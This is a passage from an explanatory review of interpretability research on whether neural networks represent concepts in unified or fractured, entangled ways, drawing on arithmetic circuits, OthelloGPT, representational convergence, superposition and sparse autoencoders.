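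Some sums are harder for any mechanism, which would increase the overlap in mistakes even in a fractured model. Two separately trained models with similar accuracy would provide a baseline. If one does the sums about pencils and the other does the same sums about chickens, any overlap in their mistakes has to come from the sums themselves or from similar training, because the two models can't share a mechanism. An overlap well above this baseline within one model would count against fracture.

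Researchers could also teach a model an invented operation through worked examples about pencils, then ask it to apply the operation to chickens. If the model did equally well with pencils, chickens and objects that rarely appear in its training text, that would be further evidence against the hypothesis.

None of these results could completely rule out hidden fracture. But if a large model passed such tests even in subjects with little training data, any remaining fracture would have to do little harm to generalization. The hypothesis would then depend on the other harms it predicts, especially less efficient learning.

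### New results in mathematics

Kumar and colleagues also predicted more broadly that fracture would be worst at the frontier of knowledge, where it would make models handle new material poorly. This prediction can be tested without matched questions, and AI's record in mathematics during 2026 is a demanding test of it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

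In November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

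The broadest evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Few mathematicians could make progress on that share of such a list.

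These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction in its simple form. Kumar and colleagues end their paper by comparing two students who both excel in a mathematics olympiad, only one of whom goes on to discover anything new. They suggest that the quality of a person's or model's representations may help explain such differences. AI models have now made new discoveries, so in this comparison they resemble the student who did.

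One possible defence is that mathematics isn't thinly covered. A new theorem may have no precedent, but its proof can combine techniques that appear in thousands of papers, and models can also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This would fit Sheppard and colleagues' suggestion that a model might be unified in some subjects and fractured in others. But accepting this defence means giving up much of the original argument, because if well-learned techniques are enough to reach new results, the scarcity of text at the frontier matters less than Kumar and colleagues feared.

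Another defence is that trying many approaches makes up for unreliable mechanisms. The small model that went from 8% to 98% in base 7 shows that this happens with simple arithmetic. It could happen in research too, since a model can explore and discard many ideas even from a single prompt. But checking only removes bad attempts, so the model still has to come up with a correct argument that mathematicians had missed, and do so often enough for the search to be practical.

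The record is weaker evidence about other kinds of creativity, because people had already posed these problems and decided that they were important. Choosing a fruitful question, or inventing a theory that changes which questions people ask, might depend more on representations that vary in orderly ways. The Picbreeder rerun, in which AI models chose which pictures to breed, comes closer to testing this kind of ability.

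### Whether better representations would have cost less

A defender of the hypothesis could accept all of this but argue that models with better representations would have reached the same results with less data and computation. Kumar and colleagues already list models' need for enormous amounts of data among the problems that fracture might help explain.

Learning a skill separately in each setting could waste training data. If a skill applies in 50 settings and takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model that learns it separately in each would need 50,000 examples, while one that learns it once and reuses it might need little more than 1,000. The total waste could be huge if this happens across thousands of skills. However, nobody has measured how much of a real model's training goes into relearning the same things, and the waste would be small if most skills were already shared.

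The best experimental support is that Sheppard and colleagues made grokking faster with their organizer. They propose trying the method on language models, but their experiment used a single rule, so it gives little indication of how much the method would speed up training in a model that has to learn many skills at once.

People learn mathematics from far less text than language models do, which shows that more efficient learning is possible. But the models' inefficiency may not be due to fracture, because people also learn from their senses and from acting in the world, and they start with brains that evolution has shaped.

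The reply also shifts the concern from whether fracture prevents models from making discoveries to whether it makes them do so inefficiently. More training of the same kind may never remove the first problem, while money and faster computers can partly solve the second. The mathematical results are evidence that fracture doesn't prevent discovery, at least in mathematics, but they are compatible with it making discovery inefficient.

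To test whether fracture increases the computation needed for training, researchers could train two language models to the same level of performance, one in the usual way and one with a method that encourages unified representations. They would then compare the total computation used, including any that the method adds. They would also need to check that the second model was less fractured, because a training method can save computation for reasons unrelated to fracture.

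## Circuit studies: is a concept computed once or many times?

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a model uses the same mechanism to add pencils as it does to add chickens, so some researchers trace the model's computation. They have found both collections of narrow rules and mechanisms that the model uses in many contexts, sometimes in studies of the same task.

### How to trace a computation

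A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each input token, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each list separately. A circuit can consist of whole heads and MLPs or of single neurons.

The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching, which takes four steps:

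1. Run the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and record how strongly it favours 158.
2. Run it on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from 158 toward 38.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) measures the movement with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If the right answer leads the other one by G before the patch and by G* after it, then:

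effect = (G − G*) / G

A lead that falls from 5 to 4 gives an effect of 0.2. If it falls from 5 to −1, the effect is 1.2, and that one component is enough to reverse the model's preference.

Researchers then check whether the components with large effects can do the task alone. They replace the activation of every other component with its average over many prompts, which removes any information about the particular sum. The fraction of the model's performance that remains is called the circuit's faithfulness.

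Moving an activation from one context to another is a better test for fracture than finding a faithful circuit for one kind of prompt, which is not evidence either way. Suppose a researcher takes the activation for "Canada" from a question about dialling codes and inserts it into a question about another country's capital, and the answer changes to Ottawa. The two contexts must then share the mechanism that reads the concept, though they could still produce it separately.

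### Local rules in Othello

The clearest case of piecemeal computation comes from OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. In Othello, a player traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own, and the trapped pieces change colour. The training data did not include board states, but simple classifiers can read the state of each square from the model's activations, and editing those activations changes the moves it predicts.

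*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the model works out the state of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward the opponent's colour. The neuron does not apply this rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also responds when B4 or C4 has the wrong colour, and later layers have to correct the resulting error.

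The part of the model that picks legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, and 610 neurons each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in just three layers covered about three quarters of the patterns.

The evidence that the model depends on these neurons is weaker. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, and switching one off in the last layer raised it by 15%. The researchers could not rule out that the model also has a more compact algorithm.

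Othello has the same rules on every part of the board, so a model that learns them square by square closely fits the definition of fracture. It is less clear whether the model could have done better. An MLP neuron cannot reuse its weights on other squares, so the model would need many copies of any general rule. It also cannot use its finished representation of the previous position when it starts computing the next one, because that representation exists only in its later layers. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that the model may already be close to the best its architecture allows. The skull experiment avoided this uncertainty because the evolved weights proved that the network could implement a tidy solution.

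The rules may also be more regular than they look. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a later bachelor's thesis, describes them as a family in which each rule has a square, a direction and a number of pieces to flip. A short description can therefore generate all the rules, even if the network stores each one separately. Only about 0.01% of the model's top predictions are illegal moves, so the duplication does little harm to its accuracy, although a simple program would still do better.

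### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic circuit in four language models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts were bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", and they kept only the ones the model answered correctly.

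In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model build up the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Only 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, about 1.5%, mattered much.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one number falls in a certain interval. An automatic procedure compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts a rule would predict, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. Each rule adds a little to the score of the correct answer, and none determines the answer alone.

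To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They also tracked Pythia through training and found that the same kind of mechanism explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage they studied and grew gradually from there. They found no sign that it had replaced an earlier mechanism, as a new mechanism does in grokking.

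The label "bag of heuristics" makes the mechanism sound more haphazard than it is. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so one such neuron could help with many problems. We also don't conclude that children have a hundred concepts of addition when they memorise a hundred single-digit additions. But the mechanism has flaws. Problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

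The study also leaves out the comparison that matters most to the fracture hypothesis, which is between uses of the same operation in different contexts. Every prompt had the same bare format, so the results don't show whether the model would use the same neurons to add chickens or work through a physics problem. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, but this is hard to count as a fault because subtraction should differ from addition somewhere.

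### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name. The researchers then graphed how the active features influence one another on a given prompt, and tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

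For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One is approximate: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other is exact but concerns only the last digit: a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. (When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, so its own explanation was no guide to the mechanism.)

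This algorithm works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10. The two paths contribute different information to the same sum, so they are not an example of fracture. Written addition also treats the ones and the tens separately. The model's addition would be fractured if it had one pair of paths for bare sums and an unrelated pair for sums in prose.

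The evidence on that point favours sharing. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes began at minute 6, and in a table of costs that rose by a fixed amount. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 supplied an intermediate result instead of the final answer.

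The citation example is the most direct evidence in any of these studies against fractured arithmetic in a large model, because intervening on a feature found in plain sums also worked in a completely different setting. But the researchers found these settings by looking at text on which the feature was active, a method that can reveal reuse but misses any context in which the model adds 6 and 9 another way.

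The prompts raise a similar concern. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes. A fractured computation would probably produce a tangled graph, so it would be more likely to be among the failures. Nobody knows how many failures are due to the tools and how many to the model.

### Shared concepts across languages and questions

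Lindsey and colleagues ran a second test of reuse on the same model by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as common to several languages, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, which suggests that all three languages use the same representation of the operation.

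The intervention had to set the features to an unnaturally strong six times their normal activation, so it doesn't show that the model relies on this route alone. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three prompts. English also has a privileged position, because the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

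A broader check compared paragraphs with their translations. The overlap between two versions is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. If 30 features are active in each version and 20 of them are the same, the overlap is 20/40, or 0.5. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which handle particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. An optimist about scale would predict more overlap in the larger model, but the check covered only two models.

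*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* also compares models by size, using Google's Gemma 2 family. The prompts listed pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the model had to continue with Ottawa. They never mentioned the country that links a city to its capital. In the version with 27 billion parameters, one pair of attention heads carried the country. The researchers inserted these heads' activations from prompts that matched universities with dialling codes into prompts that matched cities with capitals. The capital of the inserted country became the model's top prediction more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the insertion, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

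The later layers can therefore use the same representation of a country for different purposes. The 2-billion-parameter version had a weaker and noisier form of the circuit, but it was also much less accurate, and a model that often fails at a task probably has a poor circuit for it. A fairer comparison would use prompts on which both versions succeed. In the larger model, the country's representation became more distinct as the prompt included more examples, so how tidy a representation looks depends partly on the prompt, even with the same weights.

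A model sometimes uses a shared mechanism and a shortcut at the same time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the two-step path strongly influenced that answer. A model might still rely on memorised shortcuts for well-known cities and need the two-step path only for obscure ones, or the reverse.

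### Numbers on a curve

Some concepts have a natural order, and a network can represent their values as points along a curve instead of giving each one an unrelated direction. A smooth curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold. Days of the week, for example, would fit on a circle, each a seventh of a turn from the next. Moving forward four days from Saturday would then be four sevenths of a turn, ending at Wednesday. The network could use one rule for turning instead of a table of all 49 combinations of a starting day and a shift of one to seven days.

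In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that moves steadily forward as it winds around. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as the small network that grokked modular addition combined rotations. If one full turn represents ten, 36 ends six tenths of the way round and 59 ends nine tenths of the way round. Adding these fractions gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5, such as the correct sum, 95. Changing the helix also affected subtraction, multiplication and division, which suggests that the operations share a representation of number.

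The helix and the neuron rules that Nikankin and colleagues found may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a stretch of the curve, and one that responds to even numbers could be responding to a position on a circle where every second number falls in the same place. Neurons that seem to follow unrelated rules could then be parts of one smooth structure. Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that wave-like features of this kind, which earlier work had found in models trained further on addition, are only part of a more complex mechanism. Changing the helix while recording the neurons would show how many of the neurons' rules depend on it.

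In small transformers trained from scratch, the structure can be much cleaner. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* describes a two-layer model that learned to add a constant it had to infer from examples such as "5, 9" and "3, 7". Its representations of the different constants fell almost exactly on a straight line, and moving a representation along the line had approximately the effect of changing the constant. But the model had only one kind of task to learn, so it had little opportunity to develop separate mechanisms for different contexts.

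### Replacing a model's activity with an equation

The most ambitious evidence for orderly representations comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They tested whether a model represents a sentence or a sum as a set of elements, called fillers, each attached to a position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Their equation for the whole structure is:

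E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers representing a filler, and each r is a list representing its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In a simple example without W and b, A = 1, C = 3, the first position has the role [1, 0], and the second has the role [0, 1]. Then "CA" is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], while "AC" is [1, 3]. Adding the letters without roles would give 4 for both.

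In the procedure, called DISCOVER, researchers first decide which fillers and roles to look for. They then fit the numbers in the equation so that its output is as close as possible to the model's activations. Finally, they replace the model's activations with the equation's output and check whether the model still gives the right answers.

In the main experiment, they did this for GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the activations for the varying part of each prompt in all 25 layers. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

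The equation also allowed precise edits. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence, the researchers subtracted the term for "polite" modifying the object and added the term for "polite" modifying the subject. The model then responded as if the original sentence had called the economists polite. Across 31 types of edit, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time on average.

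Another of their tests bears more directly on fracture. A model would have a fractured representation of "cats" if it gave the word one code as a subject and an unrelated code as an object. McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations of filler and role when they fitted the equation, then tested it on those combinations. The equation could predict them only if the model formed its codes systematically. Guessing the arrangement of n unfamiliar combinations in one input would succeed with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three combinations. On GPT-OSS, the equation did much better than this for every task except arithmetic. The model might code a number separately for each position in a sum, or the fit might just have been too noisy.

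These results count strongly against the idea that a large model's representations are a jumble. They provide less evidence about whether the model computes each concept only once. The researchers fitted a separate equation for every task and layer, with roles designed for that task, so the model could represent a sentence's subject in one orderly way for one task and in a different orderly way for another. The equations also describe how activity is arranged but don't explain how the model produces that arrangement. McCoy and colleagues compare this to studying the structure of a finished feather instead of how feathers grow.

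They also raise a problem that fits the fracture hypothesis quite well. Many earlier studies found that networks handle new combinations of familiar parts poorly, which is odd if their representations are so systematic. A network may develop orderly codes only for combinations it has met in training. For example, a model that assigns every word its own list of numbers might learn that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", but if "queen" had never appeared in its training text, training would not have given that word the right numbers.

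Models can also answer new cases correctly without a common representation of the pattern behind them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, where the letters stand for arbitrary symbols. The researchers changed a model's internal representation of the pattern and counted how often its answer switched to the other pattern. Models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols solved new cases but seldom switched, so they were generalising without a common representation. When training continued long after performance had levelled off, the switching rate rose sharply. More diverse data produced the same change sooner. Both results support the optimists, but they also show that a common representation can develop long after a model performs well.

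### Models that resemble one another

Optimists can also point to the conjecture that separately trained models converge on a shared model of reality. To test it, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared which inputs different models represent as close together. For example, if four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another, the similarity for that picture is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more alike by this measure. On a set of captioned pictures, language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models.

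The paper's explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations. Few representations can serve a thousand tasks, so models that perform all thousand should end up with similar representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found two flaws in how researchers had measured this convergence. Many measures that compare all the distances in a representation give higher scores to wider networks, even when the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

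The critics corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs and comparing its activity for one picture with the other model's activity for a different picture. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall distances then largely disappeared, but models still matched on which inputs were neighbours. The original paper's main experiments already used nearest neighbours, so this damages it less than it might seem to. The original researchers received the work positively, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from EPFL, the critics' university. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also concludes that models share relations between inputs more than exact distances.

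Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 after training. Part of the high score may be due to the paper's use of one of the measures that width can inflate. But if the result holds, training makes models less alike by that measure.

The two tiny networks for |x| from the start show how a fractured network can score as highly similar to an unfractured one. In the first, one hidden neuron has the same activation at x = 1 and x = −1, so the hidden layer represents these inputs as identical. In the second, a different neuron is active for each input, so the hidden layer represents them as unrelated. Comparing the hidden layers would reveal this difference, but comparing the output layers would not, because each network gives the same output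 at x = 1 as at x = −1. Many studies choose the best match among all pairs of layers, which here would be the output layers, so they would miss the fracture.

Othello may be a real example. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned highly similar features of the board. If those models compute the board state as OthelloGPT does, each could derive the same features from hundreds of local rules. Similarity is evidence only about what models represent, and even that is disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot settle what a representation is about.

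### What counts as one circuit

*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* treats whether models converge and what the unit of convergence is as separate questions. Fracture also requires choosing a unit. To say that a model computes addition five times, we have to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and researchers studying arithmetic have drawn that line in very different ways.

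| Study | Unit | What arithmetic looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Attention heads and MLPs | One circuit for four operations |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons | Four circuits, each with thousands of small rules |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features of a replacement model | Two paths that meet, reused in other contexts |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Positions on a helix | One procedure for combining positions |

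The models differ, so some of the disagreement may be real. But the first two rows describe the same model, and the number of circuits found in it rises from one to four on closer inspection.

The definitions of "feature" and "circuit" don't settle whether a concept is computed once or many times. *Zoom In* (2020), an influential early account, defined features as directions in a layer's activity and circuits as sets of features joined by weights. That leaves open which directions to use, and Lindsey and colleagues say their notion of a feature remains fuzzy. In practice, researchers often call any group of components a circuit if removing it damages performance on a task. An exchange titled *What is a circuit?* points out that this differs from defining a circuit as a sequence of operations on features. One reply, in *What is a circuit in interpretability*, describes the circuits people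 find as generally "not crisp".

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) formally tested six published circuits. A good circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, account for most of it, and contain nothing unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these standards, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that several barely overlapping circuits can sometimes account for the same ability, so even a circuit that passes the tests may not be the only one. *Which Circuit is it?* studies toy models small enough that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit, which is infeasible for a large model.

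Measuring how much of one change's effect carries over to other contexts may therefore be a better approach than counting mechanisms. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 is a single result of this kind. Researchers could repeat it on hundreds of passages that require adding 6 and 9, chosen for their content and not because the feature was active on them. If the swap changed the last digit in 95% of sums written on their own but only 20% of the other passages, the model would have to be using a different mechanism for most of the addition in those passages. The test would still depend on having found the right feature. Retraining a model on sums in one context and testing it in others avoids that problem, because it doesn't require deciding where a circuit begins and ends.

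## Neuron studies: are unrelated concepts mixed together?

Circuit studies mostly concern fracture, while the study of entanglement began with single neurons. The most famous is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For years they took them as evidence that networks are tangled inside, until one of the people who had helped establish that view argued in October 2026 that it was a mistake.

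A neuron with two meanings isn't necessarily a fault. What matters is whether the network can still change one concept without disturbing the other.

### When shared neurons cause trouble

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes two concepts, A and B, like this:

h₁ = A + B
h₂ = A − B

Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the layer loses no information, because half the sum of the neurons is A and half the difference is B. Learning doesn't mix the concepts either. Let the output be w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and suppose that a new example in which only A is present needs an output that is higher by 1. Both neurons are at 1, so a gradient step of size ½ raises each weight by ½ and the output by 1. When only B is present, the neurons are at 1 and −1, so the two changes cancel out. A change of coordinates removes this kind of overlap, and gradient descent can ignore it because it moves both weights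 together. (A weight sweep moves one weight at a time, so it would make the same layer look entangled.)

Superposition is a more serious kind of overlap, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small artificial networks in 2022. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
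C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activity by the concept's direction, number by number, adding up the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer correctly detects A alone. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts seem half as strong as they are. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer detects nothing. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks used superposition when concepts were rare.

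Training on one concept can now change the output for the others. When only A is present, a gradient step of size 1 raises the output by 1 by raising w₁ by 1 and leaving w₂ unchanged. The same step lowers the output by 0.5 whenever only B or only C is present. No change of coordinates can prevent this, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. A later layer could avoid the side effect by working from the three separate readings, but it would need extra neurons to hold them.

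Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. The amount of superposition may also differ between parts of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues partly that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do.

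### What sparse autoencoders recover

If a network does store concepts in superposition, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of features. Unlike the organizers that tidied up image networks, it has a middle layer that is usually wider than its input, but it can use only a few units of that layer at a time. It approximates the activity h as

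ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which can't be negative. A common loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises errors and the second penalises using many features. In the three-concept example, the activity (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B each at strength 1, or from A and B each at 1.5 with C at 0.5. The feature penalty favours A and B alone, so with a small λ the autoencoder would recover both at close to full strength, whereas the simple reading found only half. But it would be wrong if C was present, and it would still find nothing when all three concepts cancel out.

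*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features with a more consistent meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable for characterising behaviour that matters for safety, but also describes two practical problems: even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of those concern syntax or particular words.

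One attempted remedy shows how much the features depend on the researchers' choices. Researchers working with Anthropic averaged the activity over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the average. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the autoencoder trained on averages had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Both sets of features describe the same activity, and neither is clearly the network's own set of concepts.

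An autoencoder also reconstructs activity imperfectly, so it leaves some unexplained. More worryingly, it may find order that training did not put there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers therefore need to compare tidy-looking features with features from an untrained network. They also need to test what happens when they change a feature, because changing even one with a single apparent meaning can affect many concepts.

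Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. This weakened the case for using autoencoders at all, because if the neurons are already separate enough to study, there may be few mixed concepts to separate.

### The car and dog circuit

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was an author of *Zoom In*, which had presented a circuit in InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car neuron seemed to pass its signal to a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. Researchers at the time thought the network had stored the car signal in a combination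 of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

On re-examination, Cammarata found no later neuron that uses this combination. According to a Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks alike on both sides, and they pass this signal to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The report says they looked like dog neurons because researchers had studied them with artificial images designed to activate them as strongly as possible. This method kept producing dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

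高 explains the neuron for cats and cars similarly. The neuron responds to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face or the spray from a fireboat, and round objects lower its activation.

If these descriptions are right, the neurons are closer to the unified ideal than to entanglement. A network that computes once whether something faces the camera, and uses the result for both cars and dogs, is reusing a concept. But a sufficiently abstract description can be found for almost any mixture. "V-shaped" is useful only if it predicts the neuron's response to V shapes unrelated to cats or cars, and the fireboat example is a good sign that it does. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the shape that superposition was supposed to produce, so a good deal of theory seems to have started from one example.

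### A cleaner image classifier

Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1 to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size.

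Cammarata's architectural changes removed most of the apparent disorder without any open-ended search. This fits poorly with Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that the fixed objective causes most of the disorder, and better with the image-network experiments in which wiring and depth made a large difference. But Cammarata's result can't be compared directly with the skull result, because legibility is a different standard from the one Kumar and colleagues used.

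Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will start to combine unrelated concepts. In an experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons was still interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

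That result counts against the simple idea that a shortage of neurons is enough to cause superposition. It is weaker evidence against the version in Elhage and colleagues' work, because their networks relied on superposition for rare concepts, and curves are very common in pictures. A stronger test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer that handles thousands of rare things, such as the names of people and places in a language model.

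Larger networks could also be more fractured. Cammarata found that one neuron covers many kinds of car in a small network, but splits into many neurons for specific cars in a larger one. These extra neurons only add detail if the larger network also keeps a general representation of cars. Without one, the network would have to learn a new fact about cars in general separately for each kind, which is the harm fracture causes.

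### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Language models are the more important case, and earlier results for them were dismal. Cammarata recalls a 2023 project at OpenAI that could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The essay now gives these preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model:

| What the neuron pole does | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
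| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |
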